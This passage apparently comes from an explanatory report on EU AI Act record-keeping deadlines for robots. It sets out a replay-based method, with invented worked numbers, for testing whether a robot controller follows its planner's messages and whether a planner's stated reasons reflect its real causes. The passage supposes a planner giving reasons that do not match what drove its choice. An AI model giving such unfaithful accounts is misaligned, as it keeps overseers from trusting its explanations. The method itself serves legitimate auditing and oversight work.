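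The duty was due to start in August 2026 for some systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as AI for employment decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Many robots count as machinery, and the same regulation moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 12 doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The law firm Cooley explains that the change was meant to spare manufacturers from complying with two overlapping sets of rules.

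Only some robots' planners will be high-risk. Under the amended definition, a safety component is a component that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property. An AI system intended only for convenience has no safety function, but a planner might still qualify if its failure could spill hot soup on someone.

### A replay test

A team can use its stored records to measure how much the messages matter, whatever the law requires. The test below is for a controller that receives instructions from a planner.

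1. *Choose the decisions.* Take a random sample from ordinary logs, including successes, and keep the moments when the robot could sensibly have done at least two things. Make this choice without looking at how the controller responds to other messages.
2. *Restore the same state.* Give the controller the stored images, joint positions and memory, or set up the physical scene again. With stored images, the team can compare only the first movements, because later images would depend on what the robot did.
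3. *Replay the original message.* The robot may act differently even with identical inputs, and this control measures how often that happens.
4. *Swap one message.* Replace it with another instruction that the robot could carry out in the same scene, such as "pick up the cup" for "pick up the tomato". Change nothing else.
5. *Try two other controls.* Reword the original message without changing its meaning, then scramble its words. Some models react to any unfamiliar text, as ORION did in the driving experiments.
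6. *Report the difference and its uncertainty.* Decide beforehand what counts as a different action.

Suppose a team does this for 100 decisions about which object to pick up, with one replay of each kind. The numbers are invented.

| Message in the replay | Original object | Object in the swapped message | Something else or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92 | 2 | 6 |
| Reworded | 89 | 3 | 8 |
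| Swapped | 38 | 51 | 11 |
| Scrambled | 71 | 6 | 23 |

The robot changed its action in 62 of the replays with swapped messages, but it also did so in eight of the unchanged replays. The estimated effect of the swap is therefore 62% − 8% = 54 percentage points. Without the unchanged replays, the team might have attributed all 62 changes to the message.

To work out the uncertainty, the team compares the two replays of each decision. Let *b* be the number of decisions where the robot picked the original object with the unchanged message but not with the swapped one, and *c* the number where the reverse happened. Suppose *b* is 57 and *c* is 3. For *n* decisions:

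effect = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (57 − 3) / 100 = 0.54

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(60 − 29.16) / 100 ≈ 0.056

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 43 to 65 points. This assumes that the decisions are independent. If many came from the same few runs, the real uncertainty would be larger, and the team should calculate it from the differences between runs.

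The other columns help show whether the robot responded to the message's meaning. Scrambling the message also reduced picks of the original object, by 21 points, so part of the 54-point effect might come from an unexpected message disrupting the controller. But the robot picked the object named in the swapped message 51 times, compared with twice in the unchanged replays, which is much better evidence that it followed the new instruction.

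An average can still mislead someone investigating a particular action. Suppose 60 of the decisions involved a crowded table, and the swap reduced picks of the original object from 55 to 13, a fall of 70 percentage points. In the other 40, the next step was fairly obvious from the image, and the swap reduced those picks from 37 to 25, a fall of 30 points. An investigator should use the figure for whichever group is more like the action in question.

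A physical test of this size needs 400 replays. At two minutes each, including resetting the scene, they would take over 13 hours. Replaying stored inputs through the model would be far quicker but would miss anything that happens later in the movement. The team would also need to repeat the test after updating the controller, because a new version might rely less on its messages.

### Using replays to test a planner's reasons

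The same method works for a single incident. For the spilled soup, the team could, without moving the robot, run the planner 20 times on its original inputs, then another 20 times with "The pan on the stove is empty" replaced by "The pan on the stove is full of soup".

Suppose the planner sends "put the pan in the sink" in 18 of the 20 original replays and one of the 20 changed ones. The difference is 85 percentage points, with a 95% interval, calculated by a method suited to small samples, of about 58 to 93. This would be strong evidence that the instruction depended on the false caption. If the planner also received an image, the team should leave it unchanged, because the test measures the caption's effect.

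A stated reason needs a slightly different test. If the planner writes "use the left hand, because it is nearer the apple", the team can change the apple's position in the planner's inputs so that the right hand is nearer. If the planner still chooses the left hand, its choice probably depends on something else. If it switches hands, the apple's position matters, but something missing from the message may matter too. The team can test other causes it suspects, such as a user's remark, but not causes nobody has thought of.

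Replays also need a stored message that the team can replace. Robots that use vectors need an audit of the latent channel instead.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Tools that examine what happens inside a model could suggest causes that the team hadn't considered. For example, Zheng and colleagues used a probe to find failing steps that the models didn't identify in their output.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity aren't yet reliable enough to be the main check on the messages, but they would be useful as a second source of evidence. Some translate that activity into English, and the translation can be plausible but wrong. If a translation suggested that the planner chose the left cupboard because of a user's remark, the team could delete the remark from the planner's inputs, replay the decision many times and count how often the planner still chose the left cupboard.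 Most companies that build robots on someone else's commercial model couldn't run such tools themselves, because they don't have access to the model's internal activity.
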